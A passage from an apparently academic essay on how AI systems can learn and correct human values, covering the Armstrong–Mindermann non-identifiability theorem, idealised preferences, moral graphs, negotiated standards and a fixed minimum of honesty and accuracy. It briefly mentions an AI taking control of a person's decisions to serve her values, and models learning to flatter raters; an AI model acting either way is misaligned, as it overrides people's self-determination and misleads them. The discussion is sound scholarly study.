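Baum's other example is an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that learned her values by watching her drive would speed, while one that learned them by asking her how people should drive would save fuel. Both methods are easy to build, and a designer could claim that either one finds her "true" view. The designer may choose the method whose result they think is better. Baum compares this to a nudge, in which someone arranges a choice so that people tend to choose what the arranger thinks is best for them. Letting the driver pick the method would not remove the designer's influence, because many drivers will keep the default setting.

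Baum concludes that learning values from society can reduce the designer's influence but cannot remove it. He thinks designers should either justify their decisions about standing, measurement and aggregation, or choose an ethical view openly and justify that.

### Why choices cannot show which of them are mistakes

It might seem that enough data would show which of a person's choices are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that choices alone cannot show this, however many there are. They describe a person by a reward function R, which gives every action in every situation a value between −1 and 1, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner includes the person's reasoning, biases and false beliefs. Together, R and p produce a policy π, which is a complete rule for what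 the person does in each situation:

p(R) = π.

The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is some planner p for which p(R) = π. A planner that produces π whatever reward function it is given fits every R, which proves the theorem. So even an observer who knew how Anna would choose between every possible pair of patients could not rule out any set of values.

Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result to show that an AI acting on the person's behalf may fall far short of the best it could have done. Whatever the AI does, there is some reward function that fits the person's behaviour and for which the shortfall is at least half the worst possible.

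Scientists often have several theories that fit the same data, and usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both p and R. They then show that three absurd ways of splitting a person's behaviour into values and a planner are among the simplest that fit. Here they are for Anna, with what an AI would do if it kept her supposed values and removed her supposed errors:

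| Split | What it implies about Anna | What the AI would do |
|---|---|---|
| R is zero everywhere, and p always produces π | She wants nothing and acts out of habit | Treat all patients as equal |
| R is 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and p picks the highest value | She wants exactly what she chooses and never errs | Copy her raw choices |
| R is −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and p picks the lowest value | She hates every choice she makes and always picks the worst option | Do the opposite of what she chooses |

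These splits are simple because any split that fits already contains π. The shortest program for such a split gives π when its planner is run on its reward function, and a few more instructions turn π into any split in the table. If those instructions take at most c symbols, each absurd split is at most c symbols longer than the simplest split that fits. A realistic account of Anna would probably be longer, because it would have to state the size of each of her errors as well as what she values.

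We cannot even use simplicity to distinguish an accurate account from its opposite. Suppose the original account of Anna is true, and she gives responsibility a weight of 0.5 and each point of success a weight of 0.1. We could reverse both signs, so that she wants kidneys to fail and prefers patients who caused their own illness. If we also reverse the planner, so that she pursues the opposite of what she wants, the new account predicts the same choices, and its program is almost the same length.

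### How far the result reaches

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the true account of Anna is a single symbol and every other account is very long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their result to "reasonable" languages, in which the extra instructions are short, but there is no agreed definition of the term.

They also acknowledge that they have not proved their conjecture that realistic accounts of people are long. Their evidence is that human error is complicated. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to include such details. People also disagree about what counts as rational. American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in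 systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The evidence is reasonable but far from decisive. The result about reversed values does not depend on the conjecture, since a true account and its reverse are about equally long whether both are simple or complicated.

Other definitions of simplicity do not seem to help much. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch an argument that the problem remains if the definition also takes the program's running time into account. Requiring the values and the planner to be about equally complicated would exclude the three absurd splits, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect that other absurd splits could be built to pass this test.

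People routinely work out what others want and when they have made a mistake, and they often agree, so the theorem does not show that people's values are unknowable. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because they concern which goals are plausible and what counts as acting sensibly. A designer who wants to correct Anna needs some of them too. Even to learn what she believes about transplants by asking her, the designer must assume that she is trying to answer truthfully, because her answer is also behaviour.

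### Assumptions and data that restore an answer

Most people would accept that Anna usually chooses what seems best to her given her beliefs. This assumption rules out the split in which she always picks the worst option, but not the other two, because someone who wants nothing, or wants exactly what she chooses, never chooses badly by her own standards. It also does not separate her beliefs from her values, a narrower problem that economists have studied for decades. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) review models in which people choose the best action given their beliefs about what will follow. By their count, a person who faces 10 situations with 2 actions in each gives the researcher 10 independent facts about behaviour, but the model has 211 unknowns, most of them beliefs about how one situation leads to another.

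Researchers can get an answer by assuming some of the unknowns or collecting different data:

- If they know what someone wants, they can infer the person's beliefs. One study did this with professional tennis players by assuming that a server wants to win the game.
- If they know the person's beliefs, they can look for the values. Economists often assume that beliefs are accurate, but a designer who is worried about ignorance cannot.
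- If they know the value of one action in every situation, they can work out the values of the others, provided that they also know the beliefs. If that starting value is wrong, the model still fits the behaviour perfectly but may mispredict what the person would do in new circumstances.
- If they observe the person in two sufficiently different environments, they can recover the values up to a constant that does not affect choices. This again assumes that the person chooses rationally.

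Knowing Anna's beliefs may still not be enough. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives a condition for when it is. A model of someone's beliefs is "complete" if any two sets of values that would produce the same feedback also agree about what is actually good. Suppose that the designer knows Anna believes in a loss of 20 points, but does not know her weight r for responsibility or s for each point of success. Her choices about drinkers show only that

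r + 20s = 2.5.

This fits r = 0.5 and s = 0.1, which gives an informed weight of 0.5 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.0. It also fits r = 2.5 and s = 0, which gives 2.5. The designer can determine the informed weight by asking about two patients who never drank and whose chances of success differ by 10 points. If she counts that difference as 1.0, then s is 0.1, r is 0.5, and the informed weight is 1.0.

Looking at how someone reaches a decision can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She might call his bet because she wants to win money and thinks her hand is better, or because she wants to flatter him by letting him win and thinks his hand is better. If we could see that she worked out her chances from the cards rather than from Bob's confident behaviour, we might conclude that she was playing for money. This works only if we know what the steps in her thinking mean,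 which is much harder to tell for a human brain than for a labelled computer program.

Some of the remaining uncertainty may not matter. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose measuring how much worse a system performs because several reward functions fit the feedback. In Anna's case, informed weights of 1.0 and 2.5 both favour the other patient if the drinker's advantage for age is less than 1.0, and both favour the drinker if it is more than 2.5. The designer needs to know which weight is right only if the advantage is between 1.0 and 2.5.

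### Whether people project their own ideals

Where the data leave room for judgement, designers may fill the gap with their own ideals. *What Motivates Paternalism?* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels, 2021) reports an experiment on how people use power over someone else's choices. Participants called choice architects decided which options other participants would have. The options were payments at different dates, so a chooser could take money sooner or wait for a different payment.

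An earlier version, *Projective Paternalism* (2019), describes three possible motives. An architect might act like a well-informed planner who removes options only when choosing them would be a mistake. They might project their own mistakes, removing options they wish they could resist. Or they might project their own ideals, trying to make other people choose as the architect aspires to.

Architects often removed the impatient options, although they could have given advice instead, and they believed that this benefited the choosers. They did so even when every payment lay in the future. Economists usually regard impatience as a mistake when an immediate reward tempts someone, and these choices offered none. Projected ideals best explained the architects' behaviour. Their behaviour in the laboratory also predicted which real paternalistic policies they supported.

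The experiment was about money, and the architects removed options rather than correcting beliefs, so it is only indirect evidence about designers of moral AI. It still suggests that good intentions are a weak safeguard, because the architects thought they were helping. A designer with strict views about drinking could sincerely see Anna's leniency as a failure to understand the facts, and a lenient designer could see her strictness the same way.

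### The real self and the inner rational agent

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin warned of the political version of this danger in his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*. Some thinkers divide a person into an ignorant, impulsive everyday self and a rational "real" self that knows what is good. Rulers who claim to know what people's real selves want can then ignore what people say and force them to obey in the name of the people's own freedom.

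Berlin accepted that it can be right to compel people for the sake of a goal, such as public health, that they would pursue if they knew more. He objected to the further claim that this is not compulsion, since their real selves have agreed to it. A hospital may have good reason to overrule Anna's view of drinkers. If it does so openly, she can dispute the reason, but if it tells her that it is only following her own informed values, it can treat her objection as further evidence of her ignorance.

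Armstrong and Mindermann raise a similar worry using a formal model. If a person is not fully rational, an AI that knows her values can get her more of what she values by taking control of her decisions. Nothing in their model counts against this, because it cannot represent self-determination. Designers who care about people making their own decisions would have to add that as a value, since the AI would not arrive at it by correcting errors.

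The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised the idea of corrected preferences itself in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). They were writing about economists who treat people's inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what those people would choose if they made no mistakes. Infante and his colleagues say this approach pictures each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Purifying someone's preferences means removing the shell's effects to find out what the inner agent wants. They argue that psychology gives no reason to believe such an agent exists.

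A diner might choose cake when it is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. An economist may call one of these choices a mistake, but the diner may have noticed both dishes, reasoned correctly, had plenty of self-control, and felt more like eating whatever was in front. Removing errors of attention or logic would not show which dish the diner really prefers, because the diner may have no preference that stays the same wherever the food is.

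This is a serious problem for some of the corrections that Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose. They hope that an AI could correct for the order and wording of a question by predicting what people would say if they had seen every version. Someone who sees every version may still be undecided, or may be swayed by the last one. The criticism is much weaker when the AI corrects a false belief. The success rate for drinkers is the same whatever Anna wants, so a designer can call her estimate wrong without assuming that she has perfectly consistent underlying preferences. Her anger at drinkers is more like the position of the cake, because calling it an error requires a view of what she would be like without it.

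### Raw judgements depend on the designer too

The strongest reply on behalf of idealisation is that designers still influence the result when they leave judgements uncorrected. Someone chose the sample, the questions and the features in every survey. In their kidney survey, Freedman and colleagues chose to compare one drink a month with five a day, and to leave out how drinking affects a transplant. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), what a language model learns from people's comparisons also depends on which comparisons the developers collected and how they combined them. Two designers who had not tried to correct Baum's fast-driving environmentalist would still give her different cars.

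In the invented example, an ordinary survey decision matters about as much as the choice of correction in the earlier table. If the survey states the chances of success and Anna believes them, her raw weight against the drinker falls by 1.5. The strict and lenient corrections differ by 1.4. The example shows only that the two effects can be similar in size, since nobody has compared them in practice.

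Training on raw judgements also requires assumptions about error. The logistic rule allows for random slips but treats every consistent pattern as something the person values, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also applies to it. A designer who trains a model on Anna's raw answers in effect assumes that she is not mistaken about drinkers, or that her mistake does not matter. The designer therefore influences both methods being compared.

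A model of Anna's raw judgements is still easier for other people to check than a corrected one. Anyone can ask her about new pairs of patients and see whether the raw model predicts her answers. If a corrected model disagrees with her, its designer can say that she is ignorant, confused or angry. The theorem shows that a designer who may attribute any errors to Anna can make her choices fit any values. Idealisation therefore increases the designer's influence, and increases it more when the designer may correct more kinds of error.

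Correcting one factual belief brings in little of the designer's values, because a critic can look up the success rate, ask Anna what she believed, and test the prediction by telling her the true figure. The correction can even undo some of the influence of a survey that left the figure out. It also makes the designer's decision easier to see, provided that the designer publishes the raw weight, the corrected weight and the fact that explains the difference. Readers of a survey that omits the success rate have no reason to suspect that anything is missing. A designer who removes Anna's anger can publish that decision too, but this would not show whether the decision was right. Anna's disagreement might not settle the question either, since the designer could also attribute it to her anger.

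## Ways to limit the designer's influence, and other targets for training

The strict and lenient designers told Anna nothing false, yet one ended up with a weight of 1.9 against the patient who drank and the other with 0.5. Of the 1.4-point difference, 0.3 came from how they treated her anger, 0.4 from how they described the patient, and 0.7 from which medical figure they gave her. Designers who still want to correct people's judgements can follow rules that reduce such differences or make them easier to see. Some researchers would train AI on something other than raw or corrected preferences.

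### Correcting only what people can check

A designer could agree to correct only beliefs that people can check against evidence all sides accept. This rule would let the designer correct Anna's estimate of how often drinkers' transplants succeed, but not her anger at her father or her caution when studies disagree. It removes 0.3 of the 1.4 points because the designer could no longer decide which of her attitudes are errors.

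Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) give a general reason for this caution in *Full-Stack Alignment*. People's preferences don't determine what counts as full information, or which conditions, such as addiction, should disqualify a choice, so anyone who corrects preferences has to bring in a view about what is good for people. A designer who only corrects a belief about one success rate relies much less on such a view, but still chooses which belief to check.

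The rule also leaves some ignorance uncorrected. In 1976 experts disagreed about whether executions deter murder, so a designer following the rule could not have corrected either side, although at least one was wrong. Someone also has to decide when experts agree enough about the evidence to allow a correction. If one dissenting expert is enough to block it, the designer will correct very little. If the designer can dismiss dissenters, the rule does little to limit the designer's influence.

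### Letting opposing sides choose the facts

The other 1.1 points come from the wording and the choice of medical figure. The designer would have less control over these if people who think drinking should count and people who think it shouldn't could each propose facts and object to the other side's wording. One side would probably ask for the ten-year figure and the other for the one-year figure, so Anna would see both. One side would object to "alcoholic" and the other to "alcohol use disorder", and they might settle on stating the number of drinks.

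Anna would still have to decide how much the later years matter. The sides might also leave out a fact that is awkward for both, or add so many facts that she can't take them in. The designer still chooses the sides. Surgeons, addiction specialists, former drinkers who need a kidney and the families of donors all have obvious claims to take part, and they may not divide neatly into two camps.

### Asking people whether the corrected judgement is theirs

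Designers can check a correction with the person whose judgement they have corrected. Anna would learn little from seeing her weight fall from 2.5 to 1.0, so designers would do better to show her pairs of patients on which the raw and corrected models disagree, and ask which model's answers better reflect her views. If she rejects the corrected answers even after accepting the true success rate, the designers have probably misread her values. Asking her also partly answers the objection that a prediction leaves people out of the decision.

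Her agreement is harder to interpret than her refusal, because the briefing that changed her belief may also have made her more willing to accept whatever followed from it. Edelman and colleagues describe a similar problem in long conversations with AI, where it becomes hard to distinguish what people would have said unprompted from suggestions they merely accepted.

An experiment could measure how easily people accept corrections. Researchers would show some participants the real correction and others a deliberately wrong one, then tell them afterwards which they had seen. If 85% accept the real correction and 80% accept the wrong one, their acceptance is nearly worthless as evidence, but it is much stronger evidence if only 20% accept the wrong one.

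The designer should decide beforehand what will happen if Anna says no. If the designer can overrule her on the grounds that she hasn't understood, there is little point in asking.

### Publishing the alternatives

The dishonest choice of method that Baum warned about is easier when readers see only the final figure. Publishing the raw and corrected results together shows how much the correction changed. Listing each correction separately lets a reader accept the success rate but reject the removal of Anna's anger. If designers also publish their plan before they collect any judgements, they can't choose the method after seeing what it produces.

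This lets people criticise the designer's decisions, but it doesn't show which result a hospital should use. The raw result isn't neutral either. Correcting a language model may affect a vast number of answers, so developers would have to publish examples, and they could choose flattering ones.

Even an honest designer's corrected figure can give a false impression of certainty. The remedy is to report what other reasonable corrections would have produced. The strict and lenient designers disagreed on three decisions, with two options each, which gives eight possible weights against the drinker:

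| | One-year figure | Ten-year figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anger kept, "alcoholic" | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Anger kept, "alcohol use disorder" | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Anger removed, "alcoholic" | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Anger removed, "alcohol use disorder" | 0.5 | 1.2 |

If the drinker is younger, he is ahead under three of the eight corrections when his age is worth 1.0, under all eight when it is worth 2.0, and under none when it is worth 0.4. The designer's influence therefore matters a great deal in the first case and not at all in the other two. An AI could decide the cases where all the corrections agree and send the others to a committee.

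The count of three in eight depends on which alternatives the designer thought of, so it is not a 37.5% chance that the drinker deserves the kidney. Adding a five-year success rate would change it. The designer could also omit an alternative by calling it unreasonable. Still, a critic can correct an omission more easily in a table like this, by adding a row, than in a single number. The table could also show different ways of combining the views of doctors and the public, which none of the other safeguards addresses.

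### The moral graph

A designer who corrects only checkable beliefs has to leave people's values as they are, but people revise their values and often think the new ones are better. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) proposes letting participants judge which changes are improvements. Their judgements form a moral graph, in which arrows point from less wise values to wiser ones.

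They define a value as something a person pays attention to when choosing, and cares about for its own sake. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation, but only the second check reflects a value. They intend the definition to capture what matters to a person who uses a slogan such as "pro-life", rather than the slogan itself.

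The method has three main steps:

1. A chatbot interviews each participant about how an AI should answer a difficult question. It writes a "values card" listing what the participant would want the AI to pay attention to, and the participant can ask for changes.
2. Software merges cards that express the same value. A language model then writes short stories about people who move from one value to another. Participants say whether the person in the story became wiser.
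3. If most participants say yes, the graph gets an arrow between those two values, labelled with the kind of situation it applies to.

Here, one value is "wiser" than another if someone who adopts it no longer needs the old one in that situation, because the new value explains what was important about the old one or balances it against something else. In a question about a boy who wouldn't do his homework, participants thought encouraging curiosity was wiser than instilling discipline. They did not rank curiosity against a healthy family environment, since those two values address different concerns.

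Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 Americans chosen to represent the country by age, sex and politics. Each participant picked one of three questions, about abortion, parenting or the weapons used by the rioters at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Half finished within 15 minutes. The graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, and the arrows formed only one small loop.

About 89% of participants felt well represented. Each participant also saw their own value next to one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89% said their value's position was fair. An appendix describes this second figure as the share of people with a less wise value who endorsed the winning value over their own. That is a stronger claim, because people can think the result is fair and still prefer their own value.

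Among participants who said they had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy". It rose to the top of the ranking as more people took part, although nobody had set the software to treat these women as experts. The ranking method, PageRank, ranks a value higher if people judge it wiser than other highly rated values. When the researchers counted votes instead, the same value fell slightly. This suggests that a group can recognise relevant experience without a designer choosing the experts, but the evidence is one value on one question, and only about 13 of those women had expressed it.

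### Who decides what is wiser

Participants make the final judgements, but the language model that writes the stories has a lot of influence over them. It is instructed to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people and that they don't know by how much. One way to find out would be to show some participants a story in which the person's values change in the opposite direction. If they also call that change wiser, they are responding to the story rather than comparing the values.

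The interviews can also produce agreement. In one that the researchers print in full, a Christian woman opposed abortion, and the chatbot summarised her view as helping users follow their religious beliefs. She objected that this would mean encouraging Muslims and Buddhists to follow religions she thought false. The chatbot replied that the card concerned only her own conversations with the AI. She refused again, and it asked a narrower version of the question until she answered "Yes but only with fellow Christians." It then thanked her for submitting her value, but the printed card omits her condition.

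The method also doesn't correct false beliefs. Suppose Anna reads a story about someone who stops asking whether patients caused their illness and starts asking whether they will look after the new kidney. She might call the change wise because she wrongly thinks most former drinkers neglect their transplants. The graph would record her mistake as moral progress. Participants would need the medical facts before they judged the stories, and someone would have to choose which facts to give them.

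*Full-Stack Alignment*, which shares three authors with the earlier paper, makes the moral graph part of a larger programme. Edelman and colleagues want AI systems and institutions to use "thick models of value", which record why people care about something as well as what they choose. Their examples of systems that rely on preferences alone include kidney exchanges. Without thick models, they argue, each institution reduces people's values to whatever it can measure. A social media company reduces a wish for friendship to a count of daily users, and its investors reduce that to quarterly revenue.

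They compare a thick model to a grammar, which limits how people can express values but not which values they can hold. One of their proposals generalises the moral graph by accepting a new value only if it demonstrably improves on an old one. The new value might correct an omission or settle a conflict between two values. For instance, respect for the person one is talking to can explain when honesty should come before tact. A list of preferences doesn't include such reasons, so even the rejection of slavery would look like an arbitrary change of taste.

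This is a good argument for recording people's reasons, but it doesn't settle who judges whether a change is an improvement. Ben may think Anna would be correcting a mistake if she stopped blaming drinkers, while Anna may think she would be giving up something important. The moral graph resolves this by majority, which moves the decision from the designer to the participants but can still overrule Anna. Edelman and colleagues themselves describe thick models as mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

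### Standards negotiated for a role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, would stop using preferences as the target altogether. They accept that satisfying informed preferences is better than satisfying mistaken ones. But people's values also change for reasons other than better information. A person may take up a new way of life, or learn to want less because an oppressive society offers them little. Their later preferences are then no better informed than the earlier ones, so asking what they would want if they knew more doesn't settle which preferences an AI should follow.

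One proposal is that an AI should meet the standards appropriate to its role, as people expect doctors and judges to. For a general assistant, that means admitting uncertainty about what users want, helping them make informed choices without pretending to know which is best, leaving room for their values to change without manipulating them, and refusing to harm others. Under this proposal, everyone with a stake in the system would negotiate its standards.

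Current training already works partly this way. Developers usually ask raters whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they personally like it. The ratings are then evidence of how well the answer meets a standard, which makes some corrections much easier to justify. If a rater marks a false answer as truthful, a developer can correct the rating by applying the standard the rater was given, without a theory of what the rater would ideally want.

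The approach also suits a kidney programme. Patients, doctors and donors might agree that past drinking should count only as far as it affects the transplant. Anna and Ben could both accept that rule while disagreeing about what drinkers deserve, because the rule isn't meant to represent either one's hidden preferences. Real negotiators can also reject a proposed rule, which a simulated ideal self cannot do for them.

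Negotiation can protect people who would be outvoted. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine that most users would enjoy an AI that reproduces copyrighted stories. Adding up users' preferences would favour allowing this, but a negotiated standard could give copyright holders a veto. One justification they offer is that everyone would prefer this policy on reflection, "once they properly understood the costs and benefits". This justification appeals to informed judgement, so it brings back idealisation as a reason for accepting the standard.

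Negotiators can also be ignorant of relevant facts. People who overestimate the harm from drinking may agree to exclude drinkers, and regret it when they learn the true figure. With negotiated standards, ignorance therefore has to be corrected at an earlier stage, which is an improvement because the negotiators can question the facts and respond to them in person. A general assistant can instead correct ignorance during the conversation, by giving Anna the success rate and letting her decide.

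This advantage shrinks if an AI has to predict an agreement that nobody has made. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that AI systems approximate the agreements people would reach when time and other resources are limited. It assumes that a good agreement benefits everyone, as measured by their preferences or welfare. If the AI uses Anna's raw preferences to predict what she would agree to, its prediction will include her medical mistake.

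Kazeev and Phan agree that AI should not simply match preferences, but they warn that people with harmful values may negotiate harmful standards, and that the procedure would then make those standards look respectable. Requiring everyone affected to agree would offer some protection, but only to people who are included in the negotiation and have enough power to refuse.

### A fixed minimum

Kazeev and Phan therefore want some standards that no vote or negotiation can remove. The AI's objective is competence, meaning that it solves the user's problem. Accuracy, honesty and lawfulness limit how it may do so. If it can't help within those limits, it refuses. It may not lie even when the lie would benefit the user, for example by exaggerating a treatment's benefits so that a patient is more likely to take it.

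Above this minimum, people's values determine how the AI behaves. The AI can adapt its language and manners to local custom, and it should adapt its advice where reasonable people differ, for example over how much to rely on family in old age. It should not help someone pay a bribe just because bribery is normal where they live.

The best argument for this view is that people often reward an AI for qualities they say they don't want. They ask for accurate answers but give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, so training on their ratings teaches a model to flatter. Kazeev and Phan would measure accuracy directly, by comparing the AI's forecasts with what happens. A model that overstates the risk of transplants for drinkers would then score badly, no matter how many people share its mistake. Nobody would have to work out what those people would think if they were informed.

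### Whether the minimum is culturally loaded

Critics can object that these four standards are themselves values of the modern West. Kazeev and Phan grant that their defence comes from a tradition, but reply that each standard refers to something other than what people prefer. Accuracy depends on reality, competence on outcomes, honesty on whether the AI's statements match its own estimates, and lawfulness on whether rules apply predictably to everyone. Views about gender roles have no such benchmark. Kazeev and Phan add that people who build AI already accept these standards in practice.

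The reply works well for accuracy. The transplant success rate for drinkers is the same in every culture, although the facts don't settle whether to mention the one-year or the ten-year figure. Competence depends more on values, because someone has to choose which outcome counts. Kazeev and Phan use the user's goal to choose the outcome, and treat disputes over goals as legitimate disagreements. A kidney programme has no single user, so nobody can measure its competence until people agree whether it should aim for the most years of life, the fairest chances or something else.

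Honesty and lawfulness also leave some moral questions open. A benchmark can measure whether an AI is honest, but not whether honesty should come before kindness when a family wants to keep a terminal diagnosis from a patient. Lawfulness, in the sense of predictable rules, would permit a hospital to refuse every former drinker as long as it made no exceptions. About 30% of adults worldwide believe that children need physical punishment, which is one of the views Kazeev and Phan think AI should not simply reflect. Yet such punishment is legal at home in more than 130 jurisdictions. An AI could describe its harms accurately and still need a further value, concern for children, to refuse to help a parent who wants to use it.

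An external benchmark also can't show that a standard is free of cultural values. "Follow this scripture to the letter" has an external benchmark, since anyone can compare an AI's conduct with the text, and the text doesn't change with public opinion. Agreement among AI developers is weak evidence that a standard is free of them, because developers are a small group with similar training.

Kazeev and Phan make a better argument elsewhere in the paper, that the four standards are useful for almost any goal, which is not true of obeying one scripture. This is convincing for accuracy and competence, since people with very different aims need to know what will happen and to act effectively. Kazeev and Phan concede that it is less certain for honesty and lawfulness. The minimum is therefore somewhat culturally loaded, in some parts more than others. This doesn't make it wrong, but its defenders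 have to argue for the loaded parts as values. They could do so under Kazeev and Phan's proposal to publish the minimum with reasons and let affected communities challenge it.

### Accurate facts and mistaken choices

For many tasks, the minimum removes the need to correct people's ignorance. If Anna asks a chatbot how transplants turn out for drinkers, it should give her the evidence, whatever she or any rater believed beforehand.

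The same need arises when an AI has to learn people's values from their choices. Kazeev and Phan leave it to people to decide questions such as how much a patient's responsibility should count against them. An AI that assumes Anna knew the true success rate will again mistake the effect of her false belief for strictness about responsibility. It will then reject the drinker exactly as often as a model trained on her raw judgements, even though it has every medical fact right.

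To avoid this, the AI has to find out what Anna believed, or inform her and ask again. Kazeev and Phan seem to recognise the problem, since they call for forecasting-grounded value learning. Their minimum would keep false beliefs out of the AI's own account of the world, but the AI's designers would still have to correct for people's false beliefs when using their choices to fill in the rest.
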